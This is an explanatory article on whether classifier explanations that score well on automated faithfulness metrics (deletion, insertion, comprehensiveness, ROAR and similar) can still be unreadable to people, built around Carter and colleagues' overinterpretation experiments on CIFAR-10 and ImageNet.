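# Can explanations that score well on faithfulness metrics still be meaningless to human observers?

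## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and to be meaningful?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog", and a confidence score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which calculate the label using millions of parameters learned from example pictures. Nobody can read these calculations to see why a network chose a label, so researchers have built tools that try to explain its output after the fact, usually by marking the parts of the picture that mattered. They often grade these tools with automated tests of faithfulness, which measure how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. No person looks at the explanation during such a test, so an explanation can pass while meaning very little to a viewer.

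Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took photographs that a network labelled with at least 99% confidence from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. For each photograph, they searched for a minimal set of pixels that would keep the confidence at that level with every other pixel blanked out. On average, these sets contained fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about fifty. A photograph of a dog reduced in this way is just scattered coloured specks, but the network still labels it "dog" with at least 99% confidence. Four people who tried to label 100 photographs cut down to 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right on average, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people labelling the intact images.

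So the specks accurately show which pixels are enough for this network to classify the picture as a dog, but they are close to worthless for explaining why it does so, which is what a viewer would probably ask.

### Maps, masks and concepts

The specks are a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output produced after training and without changing the model.

An attribution method scores each part of the input by its importance to the output. For a picture, these scores can be laid over it as colours to make an attribution map, also known as a saliency map or heatmap. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, also called Grad-CAM. In a photograph of a cat beside a dog, Grad-CAM colours the cat when the user asks about the label "tiger cat" and the dog when the user asks about "boxer".

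Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, which holds a stack of coarse grids $A^1, A^2, \dots$, each responding to a different visual pattern. Take a class $c$ with score $y^c$. For every cell of a grid, the method computes how fast the score rises as the value in that cell rises, and then averages over all the cells (row $i$, column $j$) to get one weight $w_k$ per grid:

$$w_k = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\big(\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}\big)$$

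It adds up the grids with those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

For VGG, a standard network of the time, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid. Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs because the software stretches this grid over the photograph.

A mask is cruder, keeping some parts of the input and hiding the rest. A mask for the dog photograph might keep the head and turn everything else black. Whatever replaces the hidden parts (black, blur, noise, an average colour) is the baseline. Carter and colleagues' specks are a mask whose baseline is the average colour of the whole collection. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) defines an explanation in image classification as a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the label when all the others are set to a baseline value, a definition the specks meet.

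Maps and masks leave the viewer to work out what is at the marked spot. Concept-based explanations try to identify it. A concept is a recurring visual pattern treated as one unit. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, give "floppy ears", "yellow beak" and "striped fur" as examples, and object that ordinary attribution maps show where a model attends but not what it perceives there. A concept-based explanation of "dog" could name floppy ears, outline them, and give a number for how much they contributed.

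### What faithfulness requires

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from natural language processing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can therefore be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

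Nobody has a separate record of a model's "true reasoning process" to check an explanation against. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests instead rely, often implicitly, on one of three assumptions. The first is that two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs, so its explanations for them should also be similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently. Erasure tests depend on this third assumption, since they expect the output to change when the parts an explanation marks as important are erased. Deletion and insertion, two common metrics for image explanations, apply the same idea by removing or restoring parts in order of importance. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the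 assumptions. They also expect every explanation to fail somewhere, because explanations are approximations and lose information, and they conclude that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, split faithfulness into two testable conditions. Agreement requires the importance scores to predict the effect of intervening on the model. If removing a part changes the output by $\Delta$ and the scores implied a change of $\hat\Delta$, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta|$ must stay within a set tolerance. Validity requires the intervention to produce the kind of inputs the model was trained on.

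The dog specks look vulnerable on validity. The network was trained on whole photographs, so an image that is 95% blank is unlike its training data. A critic can say that the 99% confidence shows how the network extrapolates to unusual inputs, and little about how it processed the original picture. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection to perturbation-based methods in general, and argue that post-hoc methods guarantee neither condition. They work at Guide Labs, which trains models with built-in explanations, so they have an interest in this conclusion, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

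### What "meaningful" can mean

People who call an explanation meaningless may mean that it isn't understandable, plausible or useful. An explanation fails on understandability if viewers can't tell what it shows, and on plausibility if they can tell but it doesn't match anything they would have expected or said themselves. It fails on usefulness if seeing it doesn't help them do anything better. A common test of usefulness is forward simulation, in which people see inputs with their explanations and try to predict the model's output.

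Jacovi and Goldberg insisted on keeping plausibility and faithfulness apart. They took the terms from earlier work, including Herman (2017). *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* separated "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the user. Jacovi and Goldberg added that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

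Later papers keep the distinction but define plausibility differently. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, defines it as alignment with human expectations and stresses that it need not correlate with faithfulness. *There is More to Attention* (2025) measures it by comparing an explanation map with a map of where people looked in the same picture, so an explanation can count as plausible even if no one has seen the explanation.

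Understandability, plausibility and usefulness come apart from each other as well.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) describes a saliency map that highlights the texture of a dog's fur. Any viewer can understand the map, and it may help explain why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". But it is irrelevant to why the network chose "dog" over "cat", because a person would hardly give fur as the reason, and knowing that the network responded to fur does not help much in predicting its next answer.

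The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which raters judge the plausibility of explanations for the label "bullmastiff", an English guard dog. Raters who know little about breeds may prefer a map that marks the general features of a dog to one that marks what sets a bullmastiff apart. The preferred map matches their expectations but gives them no information about the breed. It is still readable, as any plausible map probably must be, because people cannot agree with a map they cannot interpret.

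An explanation can be useful even to a person who recognises nothing in it and would never have picked the pixels it highlights. Carter and colleagues found that the minimal pixel sets were consistently larger for images the network had labelled correctly than for those it got wrong, so a person could in principle count the specks and learn something about whether to trust the label. These were differences between group averages, and the study did not test whether people who count pixels catch more errors.

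An explanation can even be valuable because it is implausible. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. The maps were easy to read, but they showed a basis for the decision that nobody would want. They led the researchers to the fault in the training data, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers rebalanced the images, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. A map that matched expectations would have hidden the problem. However, Dembinsky and colleagues note that a viewer cannot tell from a surprising map alone whether the fault lies with the model or with the method that drew the map.

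Researchers disagree about whether usefulness belongs in the definition of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation helps an observer better predict a language model's answers to similar inputs, as a faithful one should. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier argued against inferring faithfulness from how well users perform. They imagined a system that colours random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the colours never reflect which words mattered to the model.

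The example is a good argument against measuring how well users do at their task. It is a weaker argument against the 2026 proposal, since random words would not help anybody predict the model's answer to an altered text. The harder problem for that proposal is that an explanation could help one observer a great deal and another hardly at all, with the model unchanged. Networks that Carter and colleagues trained on 5% remnants labelled new remnants with more than 92% accuracy, while people got 19.2%.

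### The whole model as an explanation

An explanation can be faithful without being understandable. For example, a full list of a model's parameters and operations is a complete and accurate account of what drives its output, but no one can understand it.

Selvaraju and colleagues wrote in 2016 that a more faithful visualization is typically less interpretable and vice versa, and that one could regard the entire description of the model as the fully faithful explanation. In *Explaining Explanations* (2018), Gilpin, Bau and colleagues make the same point about what they call completeness. They give the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier, which has about 5 × 10⁷ parameters and carries out about 10¹⁰ operations to label a single picture. Someone reading one per second without sleep would need about a year and a half to read the parameters and over three centuries to read the operations.

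The argument is sound, but it shows only that the most faithful explanation possible is unreadable. The word "trade-off" suggests that each gain in faithfulness along the way also reduces clarity, and the Grad-CAM paper contains a counterexample. Selvaraju and colleagues compared an older method, Guided Backpropagation, with a combination of that method and Grad-CAM. As a check on faithfulness, they measured how well each map's ranking of image regions matched the drop in the model's score when they covered those regions. The correlation was 0.168 for the older method alone and 0.261 for the combination. The share of cases in which people could tell which object a map was about also rose, from 44% to 61%.

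The whole-model argument also depends on size. Nobody gives a viewer fifty million numbers, and the maps and masks that people actually use can be taken in at a glance. The argument therefore can't settle whether explanations that small would be more or less automatically readable, which would close the gap between faithfulness and meaning.

The specks are a reason for doubt, since they are among the smallest explanations. Methods that don't search for minimal sets can also highlight scattered pixels. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) compared several ways of explaining ImageNet classifiers, which work on larger photographs, and found that two of the methods often rank single pixels spread over many areas of the image as the most important. Removing these pixels quickly lowered the classifier's performance.

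*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines a parallel case in text, where a model first selects a few words and then predicts from those words alone. The selection is faithful in the accepted sense, because the predicting half receives nothing else. But the selecting half could determine the answer itself and encode it in the position of the words, for example near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". Someone reading the selected words would miss this signal. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions alone. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it recovered one model's decisions 69% of the time. They acknowledge that this does not prove the model used the positions, but the accepted definition of faithfulness does not rule it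 out.

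## How are faithfulness scores computed, and what do they leave out?

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in *RISE*. They wanted scores that depended only on the network, and described the metrics as "human agnostic". Researchers had often checked a map against a box that someone had drawn around the object. But a network may label a photograph "car" because of the road, and a map that correctly marked the road would lose points for not matching the box.

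### Deletion and insertion

Deletion needs a classifier, an image, an attribution map and a baseline. It works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and record its score for the label.
2. Replace a fixed number of pixels with the baseline, starting with those the map ranks as most important, and record the score again.
3. Continue down the ranking until only the baseline is left.
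4. Plot the recorded scores against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the recorded scores are $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_n$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_{i-1}+h_i}{2}$$

If a map highlights the pixels that matter, the model's score drops early and the area under the curve is small, so a low deletion score is good. Insertion starts from the baseline and restores the most important pixels first. It uses the same formula, but here a high score is good.

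Petsiuk and colleagues tested their own attribution method, RISE, on ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs. It scored 0.727 on insertion and 0.108 on deletion, compared with 0.677 and 0.123 for Grad-CAM.

Researchers still use both metrics, with variations. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports the same difference as "Faithfulness". For text, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or restores 5% of the words or word pieces at a time and records how often the label flips, so a high deletion area is better. Other researchers apply the procedure to whole concepts instead of pixels.

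### An example with sixteen patches

Cut a photograph of a dog into a 4 by 4 grid and replace all sixteen patches with the baseline, so that the model's score for "dog" is 0. Restoring the patch that the map ranks first raises the score to 0.3. The second patch takes it to 0.6, the third to 0.8 and the fourth to 0.9, and the other twelve change nothing. The insertion area is

$$\frac{0.15+0.45+0.70+0.85+12\times 0.90}{16}=\frac{12.95}{16}\approx 0.81$$

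If the map had ranked those four patches last, and the other twelve had no effect without them, the area would be about 0.13. So insertion measures whether the map ranks the influential patches first.

Suppose the top four patches form a square over the dog's head, so that anyone looking at them would see a dog. Now suppose they lie far apart and show the tip of an ear, some grass, part of a paw and a strip of sky. If the model's scores rise in the same way, the insertion area is still 0.81. The formula uses only the recorded scores and the number of steps, so it ignores whether the patches touch, how large an area they cover and whether a viewer can tell what they show. A real network might respond differently to the two sets of patches, but the scattered specks that Carter and colleagues found kept a network at 99% confidence with no visible dog.

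The scores also leave out the map's colours, because they depend only on the order of the pixels. If a map has one bright spot that fades quickly, raising every value towards the maximum without changing the order spreads strong colour over the whole photograph. Both scores stay exactly the same, provided each step removes or restores a fixed number of pixels.

Shape can still affect the result indirectly, through the model. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if the restored pixels form an oval on a plain background, the classifier may label the picture "balloon". So they start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which leaves no sharp edges around the restored region.

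Researchers have described other ways a map's form affects its score, but they disagree about which forms score better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that insertion favors spread-out maps and deletion favors sharp ones. *TimeREISE* (2022), which explains time-series classifiers and uses the mean value as its baseline, says that insertion favors noisy, spiky maps. Both may be right about their own data, and neither advantage depends on whether a person can read the map.

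### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and correlation

An explanation of a text classifier often consists of a rationale, a few words picked out of the text. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for rationales. Write $m(x)_j$ for the model's probability for its predicted label $j$ on text $x$, and $r$ for the rationale:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

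$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the rationale is removed, so it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept, so it should be low. DeYoung and colleagues also measured how well rationales match words that people marked, but as a separate score. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends both formulas to explanations written in sentences, for models that combine pictures and text.

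In an example from *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023), a model rates the phrase "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99.1% probability, and an attribution method ranks "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" as the most important words. Replacing these three words with a placeholder for an unknown word lowers the probability to 71.7%, for a comprehensiveness of 0.27. With the same model and rationale, deleting the words lowers it only to 88.0%, for a comprehensiveness of 0.11.

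The area over the perturbation curve, another common score for text, averages the drop after masking the top word, the top two words, and so on up to a preset number $L$. For one text it is

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\big(f(x)-f(x_{1..k})\big)$$

where $f(x_{1..k})$ is the probability once the top $k$ words are gone.

Faithfulness correlation drops the ranking altogether. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, choose many random sets $S$ of input parts, all of the same size. For each set they add up the importance values $g_i$ and measure how far the output falls when the baseline replaces the set:

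$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S} g_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Big)$$

A correlation of 1 means that the map's values predict the size of the fall in the network's output, up to a fixed scale. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the correlation is defined only if both quantities vary, so it has no value for a network whose output stays the same whichever set is removed.

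The correlation uses the map's actual values, but it too is the same for a clean map and a washed-out one. Adding the same amount to every pixel adds the same total to every set, since the sets are equally large, so the correlation does not change.

Bhatt and colleagues recognised that a faithful explanation might be too difficult for the user to understand, and defined a separate measure of complexity. It converts the importance values into shares $p_i=|g_i|/\sum_j|g_j|$ and takes their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$. In the sixteen-patch example, a map that puts all its weight on one patch has complexity 0, one that spreads it equally over four patches has $\ln 4\approx 1.39$, and one that spreads it equally over all sixteen has $\ln 16\approx 2.77$. The measure penalises maps that mark everything, but it ignores where the marked patches are, so four equally weighted patches score 1.39 whether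 they are on the dog's head or scattered across the photograph.

### The size of a mask

*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two masks for the same picture of a handwritten digit against background noise. The model can predict the digit correctly from the pixels in either mask alone, but the larger mask covers more than three times as much of the picture, including features that the model clearly does not use.

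| | Share of picture marked | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Size-penalised score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller mask | 25% | 0.981 | 0.118 | 0.617 |
| Larger mask | 89% | 0.986 | 0.118 | -0.019 |

The larger mask scored slightly better on insertion and the same on deletion. In a second version of the test, which used the percentage of pixels instead of the values in the map, the two masks scored the same on both metrics.

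The last column is the researchers' own metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI). It sets a threshold $\alpha$ that divides the map into relevant and irrelevant pixels, and then computes

$$\text{MSI}=\tfrac12\Big[\big(\text{Show}_{>\alpha}-\text{Show}_{\le\alpha}\big)+\big(A_{\text{show}}-A_{\text{hide}}\big)\Big]-\text{share of pixels marked}$$

$\text{Show}_{>\alpha}$ is the model's accuracy when it receives only the relevant pixels, and $\text{Show}_{\le\alpha}$ is its accuracy when it receives only the rest. $A_{\text{show}}$ and $A_{\text{hide}}$ are the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, stopped at the threshold. The two masks scored 0.864 and 0.868 before the penalty, so nearly all of the difference in their MSI comes from the penalty, which is the last term.

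The researchers chose this one picture to illustrate the problem, and MSI involves arbitrary choices of its own. Singh and colleagues suggest picking the threshold that gives the highest MSI for each model and dataset, and they also designed an explanation method to do well on the metric. MSI's size penalty also doesn't measure readability. The dog specks from the previous section cover less than 5% of the picture on average, so the penalty would lower the score of a similar mask by less than 0.05.

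Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, proved that under certain conditions insertion favours larger masks. Their proof concerns near-binary masks, whose values are almost all 0 or 1, and they developed it for models that recognise actions in video. Take two masks that cover fractions $a_1<a_2$ of the input, with the smaller one inside the larger one and both using the same order of importance. The proof assumes that:

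- restoring more of the input never lowers the score;
- within a mask, each restored part adds no more than the part before it;
- once everything in a mask is back, nothing else raises the score until the input is complete;
- between $a_1$ and $a_2$, the larger mask's curve rises with a slope of at least $\sigma>0$.

Then

$$\text{Insertion}_2-\text{Insertion}_1\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\sigma\,(a_2-a_1)^2$$

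The right-hand side is the area of a triangle. The two curves are identical up to $a_1$. After that, the smaller mask's curve is flat and the larger mask's curve keeps rising, so the gap between them is at least $\sigma(a_2-a_1)$ by the time the larger mask is used up. With $\sigma=1$, a mask covering half the input would outscore one covering a tenth of it by at least 0.08.

A real model seems unlikely to meet both of the last two conditions. The extra pixels in the larger mask lie outside the smaller one, so they must add nothing to the score when restored after the smaller mask, yet raise it when restored as part of the larger one. Vasu and colleagues call their third condition idealised, and they tested the size effect without it. They built artificial masks in which a fixed proportion of the marked positions came from a gradient-based importance ranking and the rest were random. They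 then grew each mask from 5% to 60% of the video. The insertion score rose from 0.314 to 0.505 when 90% of the positions came from the ranking, and from 0.282 to 0.328 when 10% did. Deletion scores changed by only 9% to 12%.

The experiment is better evidence than the proof. Some of the rise is probably legitimate, though, because a mask twelve times larger contains more of the positions that matter. The small changes in deletion scores also favoured the larger masks. The researchers had a motive to look for this effect, since their own method produces small masks and does not have the best insertion scores. They add that the effect does not arise in the same form for attribution maps with continuous values.

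### Inputs unlike the training data

All the faithfulness scores discussed so far depend on how a model responds to damaged inputs. They are therefore all open to the same objection as the dog specks, that such images are unlike the training data.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how unfamiliar such images are by comparing the network's internal representations of them with those of ordinary images. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution. Most of the deletion score, by contrast, came from the early steps, when the image was still largely intact. *Making Sense of Dependence* had already preferred deletion because it starts from the real image.

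Deletion has a different weakness, in that its results depend on the choice of baseline. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the baseline. A researcher could therefore look for a baseline that favoured a particular method. The insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues think this is because insertion starts so far from any normal image that a method scores well, whatever the baseline, if it quickly restores enough of the picture to resemble what the network was trained on.

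They also proved that the best method depends on the baseline even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. For example, suppose a bright pixel has value 0.9 and weight 1, and a dark pixel has value 0.1 and weight 3. Turning them black lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.3 respectively, so the bright pixel matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score three times as much for the dark pixel, so the dark pixel matters more. Both rankings are correct because they measure the effects of different changes to the pixels.

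A good baseline should remove information and still leave an image that resembles the network's training data, but none of the standard baselines that Picard and colleagues tested did both. The network often predicted a class with confidence even when the baseline filled the whole image. A black area that looks empty to people may still affect the network's prediction. Filling the gap with realistic content can restore the evidence that was removed. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, software that fills in the missing background will add more snow.

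Their own solution is to generate, for each network, an image that brings the inputs to the final layer to zero. This gave a better compromise than the existing baselines, though the search is not guaranteed to find the best image. Standard practice is not entirely uniform. Petsiuk and colleagues used blur for insertion but a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Subtracting one area from the other under their method therefore combines results from two different baselines.

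*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how much these scores can depend on behaviour that doesn't matter in ordinary use. In its experiment, an added component detects whether the model has received a full text or one with words removed, and adjusts the output in the second case. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's performance on the task stayed at 58.2. The result shows that even randomly chosen words can score highly, but it isn't evidence that published scores are inflated, because a deployed model would not normally contain such a component.

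### Retraining as a reply

One way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to train a new network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test that does this, called remove and retrain (ROAR). The researchers remove the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every image in the dataset, train a new network on the altered images, and measure how far its accuracy falls. They repeat the training five times for each method and each level of removal. Because the new network was trained on altered images, a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information than the network's unfamiliarity with such images.

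Accuracy can stay high even when important pixels are removed, so stable accuracy does not show that the removed pixels were unimportant. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three attribution methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Those methods may have ranked the wrong pixels first, but the original ROAR paper notes that if several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are missing. For example, the original network could have relied on a dog's ears, and the retrained network could learn to use the tail.

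A retrained network may also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes. If a method always cuts a dog-shaped region out of pictures of dogs, the outline of the hole would reveal the label.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more basic fault in ROAR. They altered attribution maps with operations that used neither the model nor the data. Information theory guarantees that such processing cannot add information about how the model makes decisions, yet it often improved the ROAR score. Blurrier masks were consistently associated with better results on three image collections, and the same pattern appeared in a variant called ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported the effect on a smaller scale, where smoothing the maps from its own method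 brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. The advantage of blurred maps here does not depend on how easy they are to look at, though some viewers may well find them easier.

ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one that made the original prediction, and it can't score an individual explanation. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid both problems for text by preparing the model in advance. During its final training, they mask random words in only half of the examples, at rates from 0% to 100%. They then mask the words that an explanation ranks highest, check statistically that the masked texts are still familiar to the model, and compare the loss in performance with the loss from masking random words. They applied the method to 16 datasets. It is probably the most convincing answer to the unfamiliar-input objection,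 but it only works for models trained this way. Four scattered patches would also be a normal input for an image classifier trained this way, but people would find them no easier to recognise.

### Comparing scores between models

A higher faithfulness score does not necessarily mean that one model is easier to explain than another. Crothers and colleagues tested this with BERT and RoBERTa, two closely related language models. They masked words in order of importance until the predicted label changed, and defined fidelity as 1 minus the average share of words they had to mask. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, the models performed almost equally well (F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7), but their fidelity scores were 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa.

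The gap came largely from texts whose label never changed, no matter how many words were removed. These made up 86% of the texts for RoBERTa and 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments in the dataset were not toxic, and deleting words from such a comment will rarely make it toxic. RoBERTa's stable labels were therefore arguably a strength, although they lowered its fidelity score. An earlier study had found lower faithfulness scores for RoBERTa and suggested that it might be less interpretable than BERT. Crothers and colleagues disagree, and conclude that such scores can be used to compare explanations of the same model but not the interpretability of different text classifiers.

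Image metrics have a similar problem, because the areas depend on how confident the model is. RISE scored 0.727 on insertion with ResNet50 but 0.666 with an older network, VGG16, and Petsiuk and colleagues attributed the difference to ResNet50 being the better classifier. If a second network in the sixteen-patch example responded to the same patches in the same proportions but reached a score of only 0.6 instead of 0.9, its insertion area would be 0.54 instead of 0.81 for an identical map. Dividing each curve by its final value would correct for that, but not for differences in how the two networks respond to half-empty pictures.

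## How can a mask that looks like noise make a model confident?

Carter and colleagues produced the dog specks while studying overinterpretation, a fault in which a classifier finds strong evidence for a label in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise. Their opening example is a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which tended to appear when a dermatologist already suspected cancer. Anyone can see that a ruler is a bad reason for a diagnosis once a map highlights it, but coloured specks are much harder to judge. Ordinary testing won't reveal the fault either, because a network that overinterprets can still score well on new pictures from the same collection.

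### Searching for a sufficient subset

The specks form a sufficient input subset. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced the idea and an algorithm for finding such subsets in text, DNA sequences and images. Let $f(x)$ be a model's confidence in its predicted label for image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same image with every pixel outside the set $S$ replaced by the baseline. For a chosen threshold $\tau$, the set $S$ is a sufficient input subset if

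$$f(x_S)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad f(x_{S'})<\tau\ \text{ for every } S'\subsetneq S$$

Nobody can check every set of pixels, so the algorithm works backwards from the whole image:

1. Hide each visible pixel in turn, on its own, and record the model's confidence.
2. Permanently hide the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, and put it on top of a pile.
3. Repeat until the whole image is blank.
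4. Restore pixels from the top of the pile, so that the last one hidden comes back first, until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

A backward search helps when pixels matter only in combination. Suppose pixels A and B give a confidence of 0.99 together but only 0.1 separately, while pixel C gives 0.4 alone and adds nothing to the others. A search that started from a blank image and always added the pixel that raised confidence most would take C first and end up with all three. The backward search hides C first, because A and B still give 0.99 without it, and returns just A and B.

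The algorithm keeps going until the image is blank because confidence can dip below the threshold $\tau$ and recover as it removes more pixels. Dropping any single pixel from the resulting subset would push confidence below $\tau$, but a smaller sufficient subset may exist, since the search visits only a tiny share of the candidates. Running the algorithm again on the leftover pixels often finds a second sufficient subset.

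A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the search runs the network about 525,000 times, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion runs. For these larger images, Carter and colleagues developed a faster version called Batched Gradient SIS. It represents the mask as a grid $M$, with 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a hidden one, and computes

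$$\nabla_M f\big(x\odot(1-M)\big)$$

This gradient estimates, for all pixels at once, how hiding each one would change the network's confidence. The algorithm hides the 100 pixels with the highest values, recomputes the gradient and repeats, which takes about 900 steps. It then restores the pixels in blocks of 100 until the confidence reaches the threshold. The resulting subsets are therefore always sufficient, though they may be larger than the ones the exhaustive search would find.

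### What remained of the photographs

The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16. With a threshold of 99%, the average subset covered between 2.2% and 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. Carter and colleagues also cut every test image down to the last 5% of pixels left by the backward search. ResNet18, trained on whole images, labelled these remnants with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the full images. All three networks were slightly more confident about the remnants than about the originals. When the 5% was chosen at random, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, so blank space alone doesn't produce this effect.

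Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the 99% should not be taken literally. Carter and colleagues rescaled the outputs to bring confidence closer to actual accuracy. VGG16 then classified only 23 of the 10,000 test images with 99% confidence, down from 9,048, and the subsets for those images covered 8.3% of the pixels on average. ResNet18's subsets grew from 2.5% to 3.5%. The subsets were still far too small for people to recognise much in them.

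After labelling the 5% versions, the four volunteers in the human test saw the same 100 photographs with 30% of the pixels showing, and then with 50%. The set had ten photographs from each class, and the networks had labelled all of them correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers got no training examples.

| Pixels showing | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

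Carter and colleagues think people beat the 10% guessing rate at the smallest size because of clues such as the colour blue, which suggests sky or sea and so an aeroplane, a ship or a bird. Four people is a very small sample, and they might have improved with practice. The volunteers also never saw randomly chosen pixels, so we can't tell from this test whether the backward search picks pixels that are more or less recognisable than random ones. But the gap between 19% and 95% is too large for these limitations to explain.

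On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the Inception v3 network and a threshold of 90%. The average subset covered 9.1% of the image, and its pixels often lay outside the object. They were mainly on the outline of the plate and the table behind it for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light. Across 1,000 images, the pixels clustered along the image borders, and Carter and colleagues concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

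That conclusion is doubtful, because the clustering may come partly from the algorithm. When Carter and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, it also favoured the edges, more than the exhaustive search did. The exhaustive search had concentrated pixels along the bottom edge for ResNet20, but only because of how it broke ties. With random tie-breaking, the pixels moved towards the centre. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that every subset is sufficient whichever algorithm finds it. But if the same network has sufficient subsets at the edge and in the centre, finding one at the edge doesn't show that the network depends on the edge. The human test also covered only CIFAR-10, and some of the ImageNet subsets may be partly readable, such as the one for a giant panda, which contains bamboo.

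### Strange inputs or real statistics?

The objection that damaged images are unlike the training data is especially serious here, because the search runs the network on hundreds of thousands of mostly or partly blank images and continues from those on which the network stays confident.

One of Carter and colleagues' own results supports this objection. One ResNet18 labelled the remnants with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, got only 25.8% of the same remnants right. ResNet20 got 29.2% and VGG16 got 27.5%. If the remnants contained evidence of a dog that any network would learn, the second ResNet18 should have done much better.

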